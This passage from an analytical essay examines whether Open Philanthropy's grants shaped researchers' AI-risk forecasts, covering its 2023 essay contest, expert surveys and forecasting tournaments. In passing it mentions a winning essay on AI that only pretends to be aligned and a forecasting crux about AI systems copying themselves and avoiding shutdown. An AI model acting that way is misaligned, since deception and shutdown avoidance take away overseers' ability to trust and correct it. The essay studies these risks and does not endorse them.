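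These answers can't measure the effect of Karnofsky's essays, which came out the following year, and Cotra posted her draft report only as the survey began. Rose thought most of the influences recorded in the survey dated from 2015 to 2018. So the writing that mattered most to that generation came from people outside the funder, two of whom had also influenced Karnofsky. The large share for organisations could reflect either persuasion or money, because an organisation can both teach people arguments and pay their salaries. The survey also asked what had helped people do good, not what had convinced them that AI was dangerous.

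Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when survey respondents saw it on a list of influences, but 13th or 15th when they had to think of influences themselves. Rose advised readers to mostly ignore its ranking, since respondents may have been giving it credit for funding other items, and since Open Philanthropy's staff could see who had given which answer. In Kelman's terms, the respondents were under surveillance. People who hoped for a grant might well have rated the funder more generously when it appeared by name. But people also remember more when they see a list, and other items moved up or down too. Asking the same questions anonymously would have helped to show how much of the difference came from politeness and how much from memory.

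The published takeaways don't separate grantees from other respondents. Some respondents were still choosing between fields, and six worked at Open Philanthropy or were closely associated with it. The sample is better described as people the funder thought promising, and so likely candidates for its grants. Rose warned that it consists mainly of success stories. The people who could have told us most about selection, those who looked into the field and left or were immediately put off by the ideas, are almost entirely missing.

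### Wrong forecasts and good decisions

If the essays persuaded grantees, they persuaded them of dates that Karnofsky now thinks were too late. He doesn't accept that this makes his grant-making bad. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he said he could easily think of people who had predicted something badly and still made good decisions about it, and of people who had done the reverse. Forecasting takes a lot of work, so he often tried to do only as much as he needed to decide well. He compared himself to a trader, who needs to know whether to buy a stock and how to hedge the risk, but not the full probability distribution over its future price. He had thought a 10–50% chance of transformative AI by 2036 was plenty to justify urgent action, and it was a bold bet compared with what most people believed.

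Suppose a training programme costs $1 million and is worth $20 million if transformative AI arrives by 2036, and nothing otherwise. It is worth funding if the probability of that is above 5%, so a funder who thinks it is 10% and one who thinks it is 50% should both want to fund it. The error in Karnofsky's forecast wouldn't have changed this decision.

But a funder with a limited budget also has to compare causes. At 10% the programme returns twice its cost, and at 50% ten times. If a global health charity returns five times its cost, a funder who accepts the 10% figure should give to the charity, and one who accepts 50% should give to the programme. Karnofsky's defence is therefore stronger for choosing which AI projects to support than for deciding how much to spend on AI altogether. His 2016 essay, which tied AI's high priority to a probability above 10%, supports this distinction.

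A published probability is thus a poor basis for judging a funder, whether the forecast turns out well or badly, unless one knows which decisions a better forecast would have changed. This also matters for the question of pressure, because applicants had less to gain from repeating Karnofsky's dates if the choice between AI projects didn't depend closely on them. But applicants could already see his probabilities in 2021, and he did not publish this explanation of how little some decisions depended on them until December 2025.

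## Grantees who published against the funder's forecasts

If grantees could lose money by publicly disagreeing with the funder's forecasts, few would do it. Those who did would probably disagree mildly, or wait until they no longer needed a grant. Essays and grants are dated, so for some grantees we can compare what they published with what the funder paid them before and afterwards.

Which forecasts counted as disagreement changed over time. In 2020, Cotra's own median for transformative AI was 2050. Matthew Barnett, a former Epoch AI researcher, defended that date as still reasonable in December 2025, in the replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. By then, Karnofsky's own forecast was about twenty years earlier. Part of the gap comes from definitions. Barnett kept Cotra's definition, which requires AI to make the world economy grow about ten times faster, at 20–30%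 a year. Someone can expect AI to match human researchers by 2031 and still doubt that growth will reach that rate before 2050.

### Sceptics and their grants

In October 2022 Katja Grace, who led a small research group called AI Impacts, published a long list of counterarguments to the basic case for AI risk. She argued that advanced AI systems might not pursue goals single-mindedly, that small differences between their values and ours might not be disastrous, and that intelligence alone might not bring much power in a world with many other capable people and machines. She was pointing out gaps in the argument and did not claim that AI is safe.

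Open Philanthropy gave AI Impacts $50,000 in 2020. Its *AI Impacts — General Support* records a grant of $364,893 in June 2022, four months before her list appeared. The next general grant, which Open Philanthropy labels 2023, was $620,000 over two years. The funder also paid $345,000 for the group's survey of AI experts, some time after June 2022.

David Thorstad's dissent was much stronger. While he worked at the Global Priorities Institute, which Open Philanthropy had funded, he gave the lowest estimate of any of Carlsmith's reviewers. In 2022 the institute released his paper against the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI systems able to improve themselves will quickly leave human intelligence far behind. He argued that improvements get harder to find as research goes on, and that one slow step can hold back a whole process even if the other steps speed up. His case is weak evidence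 of what happens to grantees who dissent, because a grant to a university institute pays for many people's work and doesn't show what the funder thought of one paper.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters worried much less about AI than specialists did. The tournament ended in October, and Open Philanthropy hadn't paid for it. In December, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to the institute, worth $6.3 million over three years. The institute published the results while those grants were running, and in September 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it a $75,000 prize for "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". The forecasts were complete before the grants, so nobody could have changed them to please the funder, though the institute could have softened its account of them.

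Epoch AI is a more direct test because forecasting AI is its job. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch — AI Worldview Investigations* lists a $188,558 grant to Epoch for work under the same name that Open Philanthropy used for its own staff's reports. In February 2025 the funder recommended another $4,132,488 over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*. Two months later Epoch's newsletter published an essay in which Ege Erdil argued that AI able to do most remote work is probably decades away. He also doubted that AI could speed up its own development very suddenly, partly because researchers also need computing power for experiments.

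| Grantee | Dissent | Funder's support before | Funder's support afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | October 2022 | $364,893 | $620,000 over two years |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2023 | $6.3 million over three years | $75,000 prize |
| Epoch AI | April 2025 | $4.1 million over two years | $68 million over three years, recommended in 2026 |

Erdil himself had less at stake than the table suggests. That spring he, Barnett and a third Epoch researcher founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs. He had left Epoch, so he no longer depended on its grants, including the $68 million.

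All these people were less alarmed than the funder's staff or expected AI to arrive later. Nate Soares of MIRI is the clearest case in the other direction. His estimate of the danger was about 15 times Carlsmith's, but he gave it in a review that the funder had asked for.

### What a renewed grant can show

These records are evidence against a simple rule that dissenters lose their funding, but they are much weaker evidence that the funder did not penalise dissent. Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building grew about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, so a grantee whose funding only doubled over those years would have fallen behind that growth. The funder could have penalised a grantee by giving it a smaller increase, and to detect this we would need to compare it with a similar organisation that had agreed with the funder.

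Published dissents may also come mostly from the grantees with the least to lose. Suppose twenty grantees disagree with the funder, but only the five who have other donors or a secure reputation write essays saying so, and all five keep their grants. The public record then contains five dissents and no penalties, whether or not the funder would have penalized the other fifteen. Nobody can count those fifteen from the record, because they never published their views.

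People can stay silent because they expect to be ignored, as well as out of fear. Yudkowsky wrote in the *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* thread that he had expected his critique of Cotra's report to have roughly no effect on the funder, so he put no more effort into persuading it. An outsider can't tell from the record which reason explains someone's silence.

Some dissent does seem to have come late. In December 2025, a commenter in the same thread wrote that they had thought Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI was "silly at the time", but didn't say whether they had held back from saying so. The commenter also thought that most of the staff working on AI risk grants had put the risk higher than Carlsmith did. If so, a grantee who put the risk at 20% in 2021 disagreed with the funder's best-known report, but probably not with the person reading their application.

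### A contest for changing the funder's mind

In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered prizes for essays that disagreed with its arguments about AI. The contest replaced a much larger AI essay competition that the FTX Future Fund had announced before it collapsed along with FTX in November 2022. Jason Schukraft of Open Philanthropy announced the replacement on 21 November in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2022), writing that the organisation wanted to keep testing its arguments. Essays published since 23 September were eligible, so people who had started writing for the Future Fund's competition could still enter.

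The rules that Open Philanthropy published in March 2023 asked entrants to address one of two questions.

1. What is the probability that artificial general intelligence arrives by January 2043? The rules defined this roughly as AI that can quickly learn nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at human cost or less.
2. If it arrives by 2070, what is the probability of an existential catastrophe because humans lose control of it?

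Six prizes totaled $225,000. Two-thirds of the judges' score depended on how far an essay changed their beliefs, and one-third on how well it clarified the concepts. An essay could succeed without changing any judge's central estimate, for example by changing the shape of a judge's probability distribution. After a blind screening to remove entries that weren't in good faith, judges chose at least 24 finalists and then the winners. The rules excluded the funder's employees and their immediate families, but not its grantees.

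The judges were Open Philanthropy employees, some from its global health and wellbeing team and others from the team that worked on the long-term future. Their names were secret so that entrants wouldn't write for one person's beliefs. But entrants could read in the rules that the judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and 5% to 50% on the second, and that the funder's published work on AI broadly represented their views. Entrants therefore knew roughly which positions the panel would agree or disagree with.

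### Which way the winners argued

The contest drew 135 entries. Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* dates the award to August 2023, and Open Philanthropy announced the results at the end of September.

| Winner | Prize | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | $50,000 | Financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| Quintin Pope | $50,000 | Human evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will leap ahead suddenly |
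| David Wheaton | $37,500 | The chance that AI will by default only pretend to be aligned is below 1% |
| Zach Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Comparable past cases can supply a starting probability of catastrophe |
| Michael Cohen | $25,000 | AI that learns by imitating people is probably safe |
| Alex Bates | $25,000 | The best estimate of the danger is about 1.6% |

Yudkowsky complained that the money all went towards longer timelines and lower risk, and he was right about the direction. No winner argued mainly that AI would come sooner or be more dangerous than the panel thought, and the $75,000 prize for the forecasting tournament also went towards longer timelines and lower risk. Schukraft himself described the winners as more sceptical of AI risk than the funder was.

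The complaint fits timelines less well than risk. The essay on financial markets was the only winning essay about timelines, so $50,000 of the $225,000 went to an argument for later dates. Ted Sanders, who had entered an essay on timelines, said in the discussion of Open Philanthropy's results that he had expected three winners on each question and was disappointed for everyone who wrote about timelines. EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists an entry that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1%. It won nothing, so arguing for later dates, even if that was a comfortable direction, wasn't enough to win. Cohen's argument also concerns one way of training AI, and someone could accept it and still think other ways very dangerous.

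At least one serious entry, by Marius Hobbhahn, argued that readers who relied on Cotra's model should expect AI sooner than she did. A commenter named Muireall singled it out as thoughtful work that had received hardly any discussion. The result looks more suspicious the more such entries there were. If one in ten of the strong entries argued for more alarm and the judges had no preference, all six winners would come from the rest about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). If half did, the chance would be 1.6% (0.5⁶). Open Philanthropy didn't publish how many entries argued in each direction.

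When a reader asked how the contest had changed the organisation's views, Schukraft wrote that the judges were looking for the best challenges to the funder's worldview, so it wasn't surprising that the winners were more sceptical than the funder. This doesn't follow, because a good argument that the chance of general AI by 2043 was 80% would have been just as much of a challenge to a judge who put it at 10%. His answer suggests that staff thought of challenges as coming from sceptics, which could have unintentionally influenced the choice of winners.

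He also said that the winning entries shouldn't be read as having moved the judges' views "a ton", although changing beliefs was worth two-thirds of the score. That is consistent with the entries being weak. It also gives some support to Yudkowsky's distinction between tolerating dissent and acting on it, since awarding a prize is a small concession if the funder's plans stay the same.

But arguing for lower risk wasn't obviously the safe way to disagree with Open Philanthropy, since much of its AI spending rested on the premise that the danger was substantial. Yudkowsky thought it was safe, and compared the winners to critics who tell a regime that it needs "two Stalins", meaning that they complain only that it hasn't gone far enough. In August 2022, however, Karnofsky had written that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. Within 14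 months his organisation had paid $25,000 for an estimate of 1.6%. Rewarding Bates and Wheaton may have made the funder look moderate, because they were closer than Karnofsky to mainstream opinion outside the field, but they were also attacking the case for one of its main programmes.

### A prize-winning estimate built on Carlsmith's premises

Bates's essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, relied heavily on the funder's own work. He searched two forums for models that assigned a probability to each explicit step towards an AI catastrophe, and found only Carlsmith's report and ten reviews of it. So he adapted Carlsmith's steps and surveyed 42 people, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert.

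Multiplying their average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe, and asking them directly for the overall chance gave an average of 23.2%. Bates got 1.6% from much the same answers by treating each step as a range of possible values, combining the ranges, and summarising the result with the geometric mean of the odds. That measure gives low numbers a lot of weight. If one estimate is 50% and another is 0.1%, the ordinary average is about 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 3%.

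Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of the winners, said the headline number should have been the ordinary average of Bates's results, 9.7%. That is within the judges' range of 5% to 50%, so on his reading the essay hardly disagreed with them. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI defended the geometric mean but thought Bates had made a worse mistake by treating the steps as independent. People who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the next, so mixing one person's answer on alignment with another's on disempowerment breaks up the consistently high forecasts and removes much of the estimated risk.

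Readers also disputed the essay on financial markets, which argued that if investors expected AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone within 30 years, they would save less and long-term interest rates would be higher. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and others replied that investors weren't considering the possibility. Barnett thought such expectations might lower interest rates if they made people more eager to invest. Sanders still thought the essay offered some evidence, since investors lose money when they are wrong.

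Stein-Perlman explained that he wouldn't normally criticise winners so bluntly, but Open Philanthropy was "high-status" and he feared that people would defer to its judgement about which essays were good. The funder had the same worry. In its announcement, it said that the judges didn't endorse everything in the winning entries, and asked researchers not to treat those entries as a guide to the best topics. Mowshowitz pointed out that this caution left readers unable to tell which arguments the judges had found useful and which they had rejected.

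### Criticism of the funder's conduct

Hobbhahn and Yudkowsky both thought Cotra's dates were too late. Hobbhahn's reasons concerned inputs to her model, such as the rate at which algorithms improve, and a grant-maker could agree with him without embarrassment. Yudkowsky called the funder's beliefs about timelines "ultimately self-serving" and blamed Cotra less than the people who chose and paid the forecasters. A grant-maker who agreed with him would be admitting a fault in the organisation. Grantees probably have more to fear from making this second kind of criticism, and the funding histories of forecasters don't show what its consequences would be.

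Critics can also lose support because of how outsiders see them. In the December 2025 thread, a commenter repeated a rumour that academics consulted by Open Philanthropy had dismissed MIRI's people as cranks, and that Open Philanthropy's staff feared losing credibility if they were associated with MIRI. This is hearsay, though the funder's published reasons for keeping its first grant to MIRI small do mention the signal a larger one would send. If the rumour is true, MIRI lost support because of its reputation among academics, and would have lost it even if every grant-maker had shared its forecasts.

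Oliver Habryka's account of Moskovitz's concern for his own reputation, in the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), supports the same conclusion. The restrictions Habryka describes began a year or more before the episode came out in April 2025, so they can't have been a punishment for it. But if a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, a grantee known for attacking the funder would have struggled to show that its project was.

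Public criticism may also have made the funder explain less. A comment on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* quotes someone, evidently on the donor's side, who chose to be "less legible" and declined to give details of particular decisions because "additional information is used as additional attack surface area". Applicants would then have had to guess why they were refused, and someone who had recently criticised the funder could easily have guessed that the criticism was one reason.

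## Estimates of funded and unfunded researchers compared

One could find out whether grants change what researchers believe by comparing four groups, which are people with and without a grant who have or haven't read the arguments about AI risk. This table gives each group's average estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, using invented percentages.

| | Has read the arguments | Has not read them |
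|---|---|---|
| **Has a grant** | 20% | 8% |
| **Has no grant** | 18% | 5% |

Among people without grants, those who have read the arguments give estimates 13 points higher than those who haven't. They have no grant to protect, so this gap looks like persuasion. The gap among grantees is about the same, at 12 points. Having a grant seems to matter much less, since grantees' estimates are higher than those of people without grants by 2 points among readers and 3 among non-readers. The arguments can't have persuaded people who never read them, so the 3-point difference may come from grantees deferring to the funder or trying to please it.

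### How prior agreement spoils the comparison

All this assumes that the four groups were alike to begin with. Suppose instead that neither reading nor money changes anyone's mind. Everyone is either worried and says 25%, or unworried and says 0%. Worried people are more likely to read about the danger, and the funder prefers worried applicants. The groups might then look like this, again with invented numbers.

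| Group | Worried from the start | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Grant, has read | 80% | 20% |
| No grant, has read | 72% | 18% |
| Grant, has not read | 32% | 8% |
| No grant, has not read | 20% | 5% |

The averages are the same as before, though nobody was persuaded or pressed. A single survey can't distinguish the two cases, however many people answer it. Selection could also hide an effect of money. If a funder deliberately picked sceptics and they then exaggerated their worry to please it, the two effects could cancel out. A grant can also lead someone to read the arguments in the first place, and comparing only people who have read them misses that effect.

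A better study would ask applicants for their estimates before the funder decides and again two years later. It would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should have started out much alike. The funder has the list of applicants such a study would need. None of the main surveys and tournaments on AI risk isolates the effect of funding, by this method or any other. They do give some idea of what people outside the funder's circle believe and how sceptics respond to the arguments.

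### People who work on AI risk

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been, first because humanity hadn't done enough technical safety research, and then because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

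Bensinger also asked for respondents' affiliations, but the answers can't be used to compare funded and unfunded researchers. He had contacted MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, CHAI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had given money to all of the others except DeepMind, and no respondent named DeepMind. Every named affiliation was therefore either the funder or an organisation it had supported.

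But the funded organisations disagreed with one another. On the second question, the median estimate was 70% at MIRI and 26% at OpenAI. Only five respondents named MIRI, and MIRI was pessimistic before it received its grants, but money from the same funder had clearly not led the two groups to the same estimate.

A research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute ran a similar survey in 2020, partly at the same organisations. The 75 respondents put the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI at a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. These answers were lower than those to Bensinger's second question, though they should have been higher because the 2020 question also covered people misusing AI. One likely reason is that MIRI staff made up about 19% of the people who named an affiliation in Bensinger's survey and 2% in the 2020 survey. Another is that the 2020 respondents chose from a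 list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have led them to think low answers were normal.

The medians differ by a factor of three, although much of the difference probably comes from who replied and how the question was asked. Those factors would hide an effect of funding as small as the one in the invented table.

These surveys also bear on Kelman's idea that people who merely comply will answer differently when nobody is watching. One respondent in 2020 recalled feeling uneasy about putting 65% on outcomes to which reputable effective altruists would probably give only 10%, for fear of making the community look weird, but gave the honest number anyway. If such pressure to sound less alarmed were common, anonymous surveys should give higher estimates than people publish under their own names. Bensinger's survey did, with a result near the top of about fifteen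 earlier estimates, but three earlier anonymous surveys gave notably lower results than his. The evidence is too mixed to say whether people in this field overstate or understate their estimates in public.

### Machine-learning researchers

Much larger samples come from Katja Grace's AI Impacts, which has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals four times. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the latest results, based on answers from December 2024.

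| Round | Respondents | Year by which high-level machine intelligence is 50% likely | Median probability of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

High-level machine intelligence means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. From 2022 onwards, the last column gives answers to a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2016 AI Impacts asked about extremely bad outcomes in general. In the recent rounds, the mean (16.2% in 2023 and 18.3% in 2024) is well above the median because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the new results, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26%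 gave at least 25%.

Most of these researchers have probably never held an AI safety grant, since only about a tenth of the 2023 respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The surveyed researchers are the nearest thing to an unfunded group, and in 2024 their median estimate of the probability of ruin was 10%. The former CHAI researcher in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* thought the funder's estimate was about the same around 2020. The surveyed researchers also expected machine intelligence earlier than Cotra's date of 2050. A grantee who held the funder's 2020 views in 2024 would therefore have been close to the middle of the machine-learning profession, and a grant would not be needed to explain the grantee's views. The same views would have been more unusual in 2016, when the profession's date was 2061.

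The dates depend heavily on wording. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 about the automation of every occupation, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than when it asked about every task. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* also has a comparison that resembles the bottom row of the four-group table. In 2023, respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample. Those who had thought about them a lot or a great deal gave similar and somewhat higher numbers. The difference is much smaller than the invented 13 points, which suggests that thinking about the subject changed these people's estimates only slightly, or that it raised some and lowered others. But people can think about machine intelligence without reading Carlsmith, and AI Impacts didn't ask respondents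 what they had read.

### Whether the surveys lean towards their funder

Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* dates the $345,000 grant for the survey to August 2023, two months before the 2023 round. The grant may lead readers to suspect that AI Impacts designed the survey to produce alarming numbers. Scientific American made a more general complaint in its headline, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

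Grace replies that funding for this sort of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of the money goes to respondents, who get $50 each, to reduce bias from people who don't reply. She says it would be odd to spend $100,000 to remove a bias and then feel obliged to put it back. Her invitations don't mention risk. In 2022 she tried versions with different affiliations, including MIRI's and Oxford's, and saw no systematic effect on how many people answered.

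People who worry about AI may still be more willing to answer. In 2024 AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the rest, the 51% of respondents who gave such an answer would represent 34% of the profession (0.255 / 0.745). The median would fall below 10%, but a third of researchers would still hold a view that many people associate with the funder's circle. A large bias of this sort is also unlikely because the respondents included people who had hardly thought about the subject and so had little reason to seek out the survey.

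The grant could have affected the questions more than the answers, because a survey produces a headline about extinction only if somebody pays to ask about extinction. Portfolio mentions a different study of over 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. Someone can consistently think extinction has a 10% chance and worry more about deepfakes, and in AI Impacts' own survey 83% saw the spread of false information as a substantial or extreme concern.

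### Surveys that record employers

Some recent studies group people by where they work, but not by who funded them. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth.

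Company staff see unreleased systems, and their shares are worth more if AI advances quickly, so the difference could come from knowledge or from money. The same question arises for the funder's grantees, but the financial interest of company staff is larger and easier to see. The difference also doesn't appear everywhere. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers in industry and in academia both gave a median probability of at least 5% for extinction or a similar outcome.

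People with a financial interest in AI companies aren't always calm about the danger, either. In 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of the leading companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Their colleague Mary Phuong encouraged people to be suspicious of her remarks because a laboratory pays her. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and says they aren't representative.

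IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a larger study from MIT, in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks anonymously over three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, they saw one another's reasoning and could revise their answers. Anonymity protects people who disagree with their peers, and it should also protect grantees who disagree with a funder. The experts thought that 18 of the risks were more than 10% likely to become catastrophic by 2030. The study used a lower threshold for catastrophe than Carlsmith's report, which makes its results sound far more alarming. It counted $100 billion of losses as a catastrophe, while Carlsmith's fourth premise involves ten times that damage and his conclusion requires two more premises. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that when the organisers asked for each expert's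 top three concerns, no risk got more than 26.8%.

Some of the highest estimates come from people who probably had no connection with the funder. At a public event at Harvard, organisers asked the audience AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment, slightly reworded to refer to "unimpeded" AI progress. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before the event began, the median answer was between 40% and 60% and the mean was 50.5%. Few members of a general audience can have been protecting a grant. They had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and that was apparently enough to put them 45 points above the median machine-learning researcher of 2023.

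### Sceptics who heard the arguments

If the funder's reports are convincing, they should convince at least some people who don't start out sympathetic. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people who are sceptical of AI risk and people who are worried about it, for long enough to test this.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. According to results published in July 2023, the two groups still disagreed widely about AI and other risks.

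The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller study, funded by Open Philanthropy, to find out why. In April and May 2023, it brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who weren't. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The worried participants were all specialists, whom Open Philanthropy's staff and other effective altruists had recommended. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31.

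| | Probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The sceptics barely changed their estimates after eighty hours, which is far more time than most grantees can have spent on the reports. They understood the worried participants' arguments, since each side could summarise the other's well. The worried participants lowered their estimates a little, but the sceptics had little to do with it. Three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after GPT-4 came out.

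The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that time will settle by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. The institute gives an example of how informative the better ones were. A worried participant starts at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance of a reassuring answer, which would bring her down to 6.2%. Any other answer would take her up to 29.7%. Her present estimate has to be the average of the two, weighted by their chances:

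0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Participants still expected the answer to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 points by only 1.2 points. Most of the disagreement was about things nobody will know by 2030.

Both groups thought powerful AI was probably coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The worried group's median was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that something terrible would happen in the next thousand years, such as AI halving the population or making most people miserable, and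 the worried group gave 40%.

Part of the gap for this century also comes from different definitions of catastrophe. The institute counted only extinction or a collapse that lasts a million years. It might not count a future in which humans survive but permanently lose power to AI, which Carlsmith would count. One reader of the results thought extremely bad outcomes were about five times as likely as extinction.

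The participants' most basic difference was in what sort of evidence they trusted. The worried group was willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments help much in predicting the future, and started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. They said they would change their minds if someone demonstrated the dangers in real systems.

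This helps to explain how grantees could be honestly persuaded by reports that do not convince other careful readers. Carlsmith's and Cotra's reports are long theoretical arguments, and they persuade people who give weight to such arguments. If a funder supports people who enjoy that kind of reasoning, its reports will persuade them without any need for pressure.

These numbers are weaker evidence against the reports than they appear, though. The institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, and many had presumably already heard the main arguments and made up their minds. People new to the subject might be easier to convince. The study also didn't test the effect of money directly, since Open Philanthropy paid for the whole project and both sides took part in it. The sceptics at least showed that people can take part in work the funder pays for and still finish with an estimate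 a hundred times lower than the funder's.

One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks this is mainly because a trusted colleague's change of mind would suggest new evidence, although wanting to fit in could also explain it. Either way, sceptics and worried specialists were both relying on the people around them, and the specialists' colleagues were more likely to have grants.

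### Forecasts that can be checked

A gap between superforecasters' and grantees' estimates does not by itself show that money influenced the grantees, because superforecasters can be badly wrong even though they have no stake in AI safety. In the 2022 tournament, they expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million. Cotra, an employee of the funder, had more accurately forecast $1 billion for 2025, nearly thirty times as much.

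The sceptics' mistake about spending doesn't explain their low estimates of danger. Those in the 2023 study almost took it for granted that powerful AI would arrive this century, so expecting bigger training runs would mainly have changed when they thought it would arrive. Small probabilities are also hard to elicit reliably from anyone. In work connected with the tournament, Ezra Karger and colleagues reminded one group of respondents about rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had them answer in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts says that nobody else seems to have found this effect, so it may not be general, but it makes a number like 0.12% hard to take literally.

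By 2026 the superforecasters had greatly changed their views on the speed of AI progress. That spring, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median answer of 2028 for the superforecasters, 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. At the time of the survey, the best systems could succeed at that rate on tasks that take an expert an hour and a half.

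In another result from the panel, the average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that events most resembled the rapid scenario for AI progress. The institute originally reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but after a critic objected, it corrected the wording in its report and in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. A question about what colleagues will think would be a poor way to find out whether a grantee privately disagrees with them.

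The forecasts for eight-hour tasks fit what the sceptics said in 2023, that demonstrations would change their views where theory hadn't. METR's public measurements of what AI systems can do are such demonstrations. They concern the speed of progress and not its danger, so a superforecaster can now expect progress sooner than the experts do and still think a catastrophe very unlikely.

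## Foundation-funded analysis that set priorities in health and law

Surveys of AI researchers can't separate the effect of a grant from the effect of an argument, but donors have also funded influential analysis in other fields. In global health, foundations funded work that changed which diseases aid agencies fight. In American law, donors funded courses that judges attended, and economists later measured how the judges' rulings changed.

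### A ranking of diseases

In 1978 the World Health Organization and UNICEF held a conference at Alma-Ata in Kazakhstan. Its declaration called for everyone to have *primary health care* by 2000, including clean water, sanitation, nutrition and health education as well as treatment and vaccines. A year later, Julia Walsh of Harvard Medical School and Kenneth Warren of the Rockefeller Foundation proposed a cheaper alternative in *Selective Primary Health Care*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They called the goal "above reproach" but thought it would cost too much and need too many trained staff. Until countries could afford it, they suggested, health services should concentrate on the few diseases that did the most harm and could be controlled with known methods.

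They rated each infection on how common, disabling and deadly it was, and on how feasible it was to control.

| Infection | How common | How deadly | How well health services could control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lassa fever | Thought to be rare | Kills 30–66% of patients | Very poorly, with no vaccine |
| Roundworm | About 1 billion people infected | Hardly ever kills | Fairly well, but treatment has to continue indefinitely |
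| Malaria | Over 300 million infections a year | Kills a small share of patients, but about 1 million African children | Well, with spraying and preventive drugs |

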